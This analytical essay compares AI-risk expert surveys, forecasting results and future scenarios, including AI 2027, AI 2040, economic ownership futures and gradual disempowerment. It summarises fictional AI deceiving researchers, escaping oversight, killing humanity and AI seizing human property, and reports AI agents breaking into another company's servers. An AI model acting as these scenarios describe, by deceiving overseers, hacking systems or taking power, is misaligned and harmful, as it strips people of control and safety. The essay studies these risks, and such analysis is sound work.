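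*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks. They rated the severity only of risks they had expertise in, but everyone chose three top concerns from the whole list. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked 8th among the top concerns but 20th for severity, so the whole panel ranked it much higher than those with expertise in it did. The study suggests that risks outside a person's field may seem more pressing because they are prominent, or that the severity scale left something out. If prominence is the reason, the high ratings for deepfakes in the AI Impacts survey may partly reflect news coverage.

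The experts also disagreed widely. If they had each chosen three risks at random, about 12.5 percent of them would have picked any given risk. In the survey, 26.8 percent picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 23.5 percent picked the centralisation of power, the second most common.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, who know firsthand how companies use their internal models. Concentrated power was also among their most frequent concerns, along with rapid progress that companies keep secret. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most advanced coding and research systems for themselves. Under these conditions, a small group could use AI to seize power.

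CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports on a September 2026 poll of 2,051 American adults, who, like the researchers, worried more that people would use AI to harm others than that AI would act on its own. Since people with no technical training rank these risks in the same order, the researchers' ranking may have little to do with what they know about AI.

### Who answers

Surveys like these can also be biased if worried people are more likely to reply. This effect can be large. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40 and 60 percent. The wording and date differed from the 2023 survey's, but most of the gap between the two results probably comes from who chose to attend.

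Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey leaned towards alarm. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that the organisers paid people to take part, and that about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. Her best evidence is that researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so are unlikely to have replied out of fear of extinction, gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5 percent. This makes a large bias towards worried people unlikely in the 2023 survey, which had a 15 percent response rate. Grace still says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable.

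AI Impacts' sample probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to at the venues from which it is drawn. Some of those insiders are much more worried. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees, in which Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half. The interviewers found people through their own contacts, so this group isn't representative either.

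Irving also thinks companies exaggerate how much competition constrains them, because any of them could stop on its own. If he is right, what looks like a coordination problem is partly a choice by a few executives, and a treaty might be less necessary than the companies suggest.

### Who experts think should act

Researchers who think the risks are serious disagree about what to do. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 34 percent of respondents said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34 percent if it developed more slowly, and 29 percent if it kept its current pace. A larger share, 72 percent, wanted more research on AI safety.

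The experts in the 272-person study mostly held developers and governments responsible for addressing the risks, but thought users and the public were the most exposed to them. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that this gives the responsible parties poor incentives. A law that made developers pay for the harm they caused would partly correct those incentives without making anyone more public-spirited, so where legislators are willing to pass one, the limit is one of design.

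### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk compared experts with "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The two groups argued for months, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, but their estimates hardly moved closer together. This is discouraging for anyone who expects reflection to produce agreement, although the groups disagreed about facts rather than values.

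Experts and superforecasters both underestimated how fast AI would improve. Experts gave AI an 8.6 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The experts did better on this question, but it was about what AI can do, which is where their knowledge should help most.

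By 2026, superforecasters were no longer always more cautious than experts. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

These panels mostly predict capabilities and adoption, and knowing when AI will be able to finish an eight-hour task doesn't tell us whether people will use it well. Their results are also easy to misreport. On one question for LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular expert panel, the average expert predicted that 23 percent of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The Institute first presented this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress and then corrected it, according to a comment on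 its *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who was certain that progress would be slow could still have predicted that 23 percent of panelists would call it rapid.

### Answers from before the attack

The AI Impacts results were 21 months old when they were published. The respondents answered before OpenAI's agents broke into another company and before the pauses that followed. Their expected dates may have changed too, since the forecast year for a 50 percent chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2059 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

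The concern ratings seem to change more slowly. PYMNTS reports 2023 figures of 86 percent for false information, 79 percent for manipulation, 73 percent for authoritarian control and 71 percent for inequality, all within about four points of the 2024 figures.

An early poll suggests that, even after the attack, researchers still worry more about people than about AI that acts against its developers' wishes. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews polled 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, and most saw the main risks in how people might use AI and in its effects on society. With so few respondents, the margin of error is about ten points even if the sample was random. Nearly two thirds also found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, so many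 evidently worried about both kinds of risk.

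## What scenario analyses assume and show

Scenario writers explain step by step how a future could happen, which survey respondents don't have to do when they give a probability for a disaster. The writers usually don't say how likely their scenarios are. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), describes its scenarios as tools for exploring uncertainty and testing policies, not as predictions.

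### What a scenario can establish

A good scenario shows how each step towards an outcome could follow from the one before, and which assumptions produce that outcome. Writing out the steps can also expose gaps in a plan. A Lawfare podcast calls testing a policy this way "scenario scrutiny". For example, a treaty on AI may seem sensible only because its supporters haven't had to say who inspects the data centres and what happens when a government refuses.

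A coherent scenario can still be unlikely. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about an 11 percent chance, even though no single step looks doubtful. Its ending may be more likely, because other scenarios could lead to it.

Readers tend to find a detailed story more believable than they should. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations within a year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although a break in relations together with an invasion can't be more likely than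 a break for any reason.

Scenarios are easier to compare once it is clear what each holds fixed, what it varies, and which single change would reverse its ending. Finding that change is the closest thing a scenario offers to a test for the binding constraint.

### Two endings for AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up AI research. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed. China's leading company has stolen an earlier system and is a couple of months behind. Agent-4 doesn't have the goals OpenBrain intended, because training rewarded success at tasks and could check honesty only in a narrow range of cases.

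A committee of executives and officials must then choose whether to continue or slow down. In the "race" ending, it votes to continue, by six to four according to Knowt's study notes, *AI 2027*. Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, and once there are enough robots that the AI no longer needs people, it kills everyone with a biological weapon. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* dates the killing to mid-2030.

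TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025) summarises the "slowdown" ending, in which the American government pools the country's computing power and brings outside researchers into OpenBrain. The company switches to AI systems that reason in text people can read, so researchers can catch bad goals as they emerge. The result is a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at every mental task, that obeys a committee of company leaders and government officials.

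The technology, the rivalry with China and the leaders' characters are the same in both endings of AI 2027. Only the vote differs, and two members changing sides would reverse it. But the vote is decisive only because the scenario assumes that Agent-4 has the wrong goals and that its readable reasoning reveals the problem, so the contrast supports the human view less than it seems to. Voting to continue would not have led to this disaster if Agent-4 had had the right goals, and voting to slow down might not have prevented it if the problem had stayed hidden.

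The race ending is a design limit under the repair test, because a better-aligned AI would have saved everyone without changing the committee, and so would a rule requiring a halt after that kind of warning. OpenAI adopted a rule roughly like this after the July attack on Hugging Face, so people with similar motives sometimes accept such rules, at least after a scare.

The slowdown ending replaces this limit with a human one. The AI does what a small committee wants, so the future depends on the committee's goals and whether it ever gives up power. In an introduction to the team's later work, Rodriguez and Cox summarise the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

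The authors wrote the race ending first, without aiming for a particular result. They then wrote the slowdown ending as a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises, which was harder and took several attempts. The race ending is therefore closer to a forecast. The slowdown ending shows that a way out exists if its assumptions hold, but gives little idea of how likely people are to find it.

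### What later events can check

In January 2026, the authors moved their date for AI that can code autonomously from 2027 to the early 2030s, and gave 2034 for superintelligence, as the Irish Examiner reported. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. He added that the team had expected a later date than 2027 even when it published. (They had called 2027 the single most likely year, which can be earlier than the middle of a forecast.)

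Other predictions did better. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* credits *AI 2027* with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, helped write the scenario, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the prediction was specific enough for anyone to check.

The politics of 2026 differed from those in *AI 2027*. In the scenario, companies that have fallen behind ask for regulation to slow the leader, which has the President's support and ignores them. In reality, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a slowdown while their companies were among the leaders. The scenario also has OpenBrain's safety team find in January 2027 that an AI would probably be able to hack into other servers. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers six months earlier, in July 2026.

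These checks provide little evidence about the endings. If the first three steps of the ten-step story come true, the chance of the whole story rises from 11 to 21 percent, but the other seven steps are as uncertain as before. A later date also hardly affects the assumption that decides the ending, since a committee could face the same vote in 2034.

The AI Futures Project's sequel, *AI 2040*, is openly a recommendation. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040 and use the time to solve alignment and spread power more widely. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo wants AI companies to be open about everything except the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) so that outsiders can check their work.

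The scenario's ending depends mainly on the assumption that both governments keep the agreement, and undetected cheating by either could reverse that ending. The INF Treaty of 1987 is a partial precedent. It let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites, and it survived until 2019. This supports treating the limit as one of technical design and governance, though missiles are much easier to count than training runs.

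### Who owns the machines

Growiec and colleagues describe five economic futures in which governments introduce no new policies. In three of them, people own all the machines, and the only difference is how many essential tasks AI can do alone. In the other two, AI systems control wealth. The economists assume that capital and skills stay as unequally spread among people as they are now, and they don't specify people's preferences.

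If AI can do every essential task, nearly all income goes to the owners of the hardware. Spreading that ownership, or taxing it and sharing the revenue, would distribute income more widely. For example, a 50 percent tax on capital income, shared out equally, would halve the gap between each person's income and the average.

The details of the rule matter. A "token tax" on the use of AI software, which some writers want governments to pass soon, could reduce inequality at first, but in this model it eventually becomes irrelevant because income shifts from the software to the computers and robots that run it.

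Universal basic capital would instead give everyone a share of capital income that they couldn't sell. Growiec and colleagues point out that these payments would grow automatically with the economy. A cash income would need regular increases, and owners of capital would have a reason to lobby against them. Both policies could produce the same incomes in the first year, but basic capital would depend less on the goodwill of later politicians, so good design can sometimes make human limits matter less.

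In the "dual economy", AI systems keep and reinvest what they earn but respect human property. Suppose people start with 99 percent of all capital, and their capital grows by 3 percent a year while AI-owned capital grows by 10 percent.

| Years | Growth in human-owned capital | Human share of all capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 99% |
| 70 | 8× | 50% |
| 140 | 63× | 1% |

People could be far richer than today yet own almost nothing compared with AI. Inequality among people might even be low, so the usual statistics would look reassuring. A law that only people may own capital would fail to prevent this if people helped AI evade it. Growiec and colleagues note that managers might voluntarily hand control to AI to raise profits, and that AI could operate through human "puppets".

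In the last scenario, the AI systems stop respecting human property and take everything, perhaps after a conflict over land or energy. Human incomes are then whatever the AI chooses, possibly zero. Whether people become 63 times richer or have nothing depends only on whether the AI respects their property, so the limit is one of design.

### A government that forgets how to govern

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) describes how gradual disempowerment could happen without a disobedient AI or a malicious official. In the scenario, set around 2049, governments use AI systems that draw attention to whatever is most dramatic. Officials spend money on visible crises, and agencies that work on prevention lose their experts. People get worse at making decisions, so governments delegate more to AI. Elections continue, but nobody has the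 skills to challenge the AI systems' recommendations.

Sahoo represents the process with an equation for C, the human capacity to question and change AI decisions:

C next year = C this year × (1 − δ·D − α·U)

D is the share of decisions that governments delegate to AI, and U is 1 if human skills go unused and 0 if they are used. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. With complete delegation and no practice, capacity falls by 17 percent a year, to about 6 percent of its original level after 15 years. In the main simulation, governments pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. They pass it after 40 to 50 years if decay is slower, and after 8 to 12 if it is faster.

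The equation guarantees the same ending for all these rates because it lets capacity fall or stay level but never rise. Sahoo nevertheless treats the consistent ending as a strength. Even if governments delegated only a tenth of decisions, kept their skills in use and lost capacity at the slowest rate Sahoo tests, they would have 5 percent of it left after a thousand years. If training restored a tenth of the missing capacity each year, capacity would settle at about 37 percent even with complete delegation. Whether that would be enough depends on where the point of no return lies.

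The outcome of this scenario therefore depends on whether lost expertise is rebuilt. Sahoo rules this out because rebuilding would compete for money with urgent crises and cheap AI. That reasoning is plausible for a single agency with a tight budget, but less convincing for a whole society over decades, since it leaves out the public resistance that Jedlička thinks such accounts neglect.

The supporting data are also weak. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from 86 to 52 percent of all federal spending. Those percentages can't be right as described, because they imply a federal budget of under $180 billion, when it was already over $2 trillion in 2007. They may be shares of prevention and emergency spending combined. Most of the decline would also have happened before governments could delegate much to AI.

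In Sahoo's simulation, registers for challenging AI decisions and rules that reserve some attention for long-term problems only delay the collapse. Prevention budgets that cannot be diverted to crises delay it to about 38 years. Adding compulsory human deliberation, public forums on values, and barriers between economic and political power lets capacity recover. The simulation must therefore include some process that the equation omits.

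By the repair test, this is a design limit if governments act early, because legislators with ordinary motives can agree to limit their own power. They have made central banks independent, for example, even though this stops them from cutting interest rates before an election. The limit could become a human one if a government waited until its experts had left, because it might then have nobody able to argue for the rule.

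### Hopeful futures

Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* introduces two scenarios for 2035 from the institute's Existential Hope programme. It presents them as starting points for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements", and links their milestones to questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. In a Future of Life Institute podcast, Beatrice Erkers, who heads the programme, discusses the scenarios as alternatives to a race towards AGI and considers how to combine them.

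In the "tool AI" future, systems are powerful but have little ability to act on their own. Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning positive futures with technology* says they speed up progress without replacing people. This requires developers to keep refusing to build more independent systems, despite strong reasons to build them. AI that can replace people could eventually produce far more than AI that only complements them, as in the worked example near the start. A country that built only tools might give up most of that extra output, and a single powerful rival that built more independent systems could reverse the outcome.

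The other future follows d/acc, an idea from the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who advised the project. D/acc means speeding up defensive, decentralised and democratic technologies. Vaccines and secure software are examples because they protect people without giving anyone much power over others.

The d/acc future depends on defence staying ahead of attack, which is also one of Assadi's conditions for escaping competition. If someone found a cheap weapon that was very hard to defend against, decentralisation could make matters worse by giving more people the means to build it. Better research can shift the balance towards defence, so the limit is partly one of design. But part of the limit may come from physics or biology, which neither better rules nor better people could change, and the repair test has no category for limits of that kind.

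### Everything that has to go wrong

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis dated October 2026, describes multiple routes to disaster rather than a single scenario. An AI could pursue the wrong goals, a person could misuse it, an organisation could make mistakes, or competition could push companies to release unsafe systems. Several barriers make such a disaster harder to reach.

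- Alignment gives the AI the intended goals.
- Evaluation reveals what it can do.
- Containment limits what it can reach.
- Governance decides whether anyone may use it.
- Intervention stops harm that has begun.
- Preservation and recovery keep a catastrophe from becoming permanent.

Not every route has to pass all six, and a strong enough barrier can stop a route by itself. The analysis gives no probabilities and doesn't rank the assumptions, so it can't show which limit is decisive. It does help interpret other scenarios. In *AI 2027*, for instance, before the committee votes, researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is deceiving them. Better evaluation alone might have changed a few votes, but a governance failure decided the ending.

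Its warning about shared weaknesses affects the calculation most. If six barriers each fail independently one time in ten, all six fail together one time in a million. If there is also a 1 percent chance of a common cause that defeats them all, the risk is 10,000 times higher. The July attack had such a common cause, since one company ran the test, set the restrictions, monitored the agents and decided whether to continue.

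The analysis also separates sudden catastrophes from gradual losses of control. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20 percent chance of a sudden catastrophe, a 10 percent chance that such a catastrophe would be permanent, and a further 5 percent chance that people permanently lose control without any catastrophe. The total risk of a permanent catastrophe or loss of control is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.05, or 7 percent. Preventing every sudden catastrophe would remove only 2 of those 7 points, so a government could become very good at handling emergencies and still leave most of the risk in place.

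### The scenarios compared

The table applies the repair test to each scenario. For the hopeful scenarios, it classifies the limit that would apply if the deciding assumption failed.

| Scenario | Deciding assumption | Human or design limit | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | Leaders keep using a misaligned AI | Design | 2030 |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | A small group controls an aligned AI | Human, if the group would reject limits on its power | About 2030 |
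| *AI 2040* | Two governments keep a verified agreement | Design if both would enforce it, otherwise human | 2040 |
| People own all the machines | Ownership of capital stays concentrated | Design where governments can tax or share capital | None given |
| Dual economy | AI keeps and reinvests its earnings | Design, unless people help AI evade the law | None given |
| AI-run economy | AI ignores human property | Design | None given |
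| Policy myopia | Lost human capacity never recovers | Design early, human later | About 2049 |
| Tool AI | Developers keep AI from acting independently | Design if rivals accept the same rule, otherwise human | 2035 |
| d/acc | Defence stays ahead of attack | Design, as far as nature allows | 2035 |
| Failure-mode analysis | Every barrier on some route fails | Depends on the barrier | None given |

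Design appears in nearly every row, but that doesn't make it the main limit on the long-run future. The analysts chose which factors to vary, and a scenario analysis can't show that a factor is decisive if it holds that factor constant.

### What the authors hold fixed

Researchers who write scenarios mostly vary the factors their own field studies. Economists vary what AI can replace and who owns capital, while safety researchers vary alignment and oversight. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, considers four technical routes to superintelligence and the obstacles along them, but leaves legal and regulatory constraints outside its scope. These choices are reasonable for specialists, but they mean that a tally of the results would mostly reflect how many people work in each field.

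A more systematic method only partly avoids this. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) used morphological analysis, in which researchers list the features that could vary and the values each could take, then look for combinations that fit together. Six features with three values each would give 729 combinations, so researchers still have to choose a few. Özcan and colleagues chose five. AI World describes four of them as runaway self-improvement, dominance by a few companies, international diplomacy, and an arms race between America and China. These differ in how fast technology advances and how companies and states behave, but not in how much people care about strangers or how willing they are to change their minds.

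The same is true of nearly all the scenarios in the table. The committee in *AI 2027* has the same members in both endings, and Sahoo's officials respond rationally to their incentives throughout. The failure-mode analysis includes malicious users but doesn't cover what would happen if there were fewer of them. The scenarios may hold human motives fixed partly because nobody has a good way to forecast them, whereas computing power has followed a fairly steady trend. This practical choice isn't evidence that motives matter little.

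Most of the dated scenarios also end within about 25 years. A future that looks good in 2035 could still go wrong by 2135, unless something locks it in first. Even on MacAskill's estimate, about two thirds of the variance in the future's value would still be unsettled at the end of this century. The economic scenarios cover longer periods, but they describe incomes and ownership, and a rich civilisation could still do very little of value with its wealth.

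### Two cases that are mostly missing

A simple set of four scenarios would show more, one for each combination of good or bad design and favourable or unfavourable human conditions. Design is good if AI systems have the intended goals and rules prevent any small group from taking control. Human conditions are favourable if leaders and the public care about others, keep their promises and admit mistakes. The economic futures and the failure-mode analysis don't fit any of these combinations because neither specifies human conditions.

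| | Favourable human conditions | Unfavourable human conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Good design | *AI 2040*, tool AI, d/acc | *AI 2027* slowdown ending, in part |
| Poor design | None | *AI 2027* race ending, policy myopia |

Most of the scenarios describe worlds in which human society and the technical design and governance of AI are either both good or both bad. These scenarios can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect worlds of the first kind to go well and worlds of the second kind to go badly. The mixed cases, in which only one condition is good, matter more. Suppose the future is worth 80 out of 100 when both conditions are good and 5 when both are bad. The values of the two mixed cases would then show what kind of limit humanity faces.

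| Good design, unfavourable people | Poor design, favourable people | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | Design is the binding limit |
| 10 | 70 | Human conditions are the binding limit |
| 10 | 10 | The two are complements, and fixing one does little |
| 70 | 70 | The two are substitutes, and either is enough |

None of the scenarios combines poor design with favourable people. Such a scenario might follow honest, cooperative governments and careful engineers who misunderstand how training shapes an AI's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument implies that these people would also fail if they built superhuman AI with present methods. An optimist would expect them to notice the problem and stop. Writing out the steps would show what they would need to notice, and when.

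The scenarios only partly cover the combination of good design and unfavourable people. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the AI is aligned, but the rules leave power with a small committee, and the story stops soon after the committee gains it. A fuller scenario would start with working safeguards and power divided among many groups, then follow selfish or vengeful people for several centuries. It would show whether the safeguards could hold when many of the people living under them wanted to remove them.

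Writers may avoid the mixed cases because good people tend to produce good designs. Climate researchers have faced a similar problem, and they test the same climate targets in several kinds of society. These societies are described in the UN climate panel's shared socioeconomic pathways, one of the sources that the Centre for Future Generations drew on for its AI scenarios. In *Scenarios towards limiting global mean temperature increase below 1.5 °C* (2018), Joeri Rogelj and colleagues found that none of their models could meet the strictest target in a world of nationalism and regional rivalry, but at least some could in each of the other societies. The models also reflect their makers' assumptions, but they show where social conditions could make a policy fail even though it works elsewhere.

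AI researchers could try something similar with the role-playing exercises they already run. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 of them. Organisers could assign each player's motives at random, independently of whether the AI in the game was aligned, and compare the endings. Ten games for each combination would reveal only large differences, since seven good endings against three could easily be chance. The players would also be ordinary people pretending to be unusually kind or cruel for an afternoon with nothing at stake.
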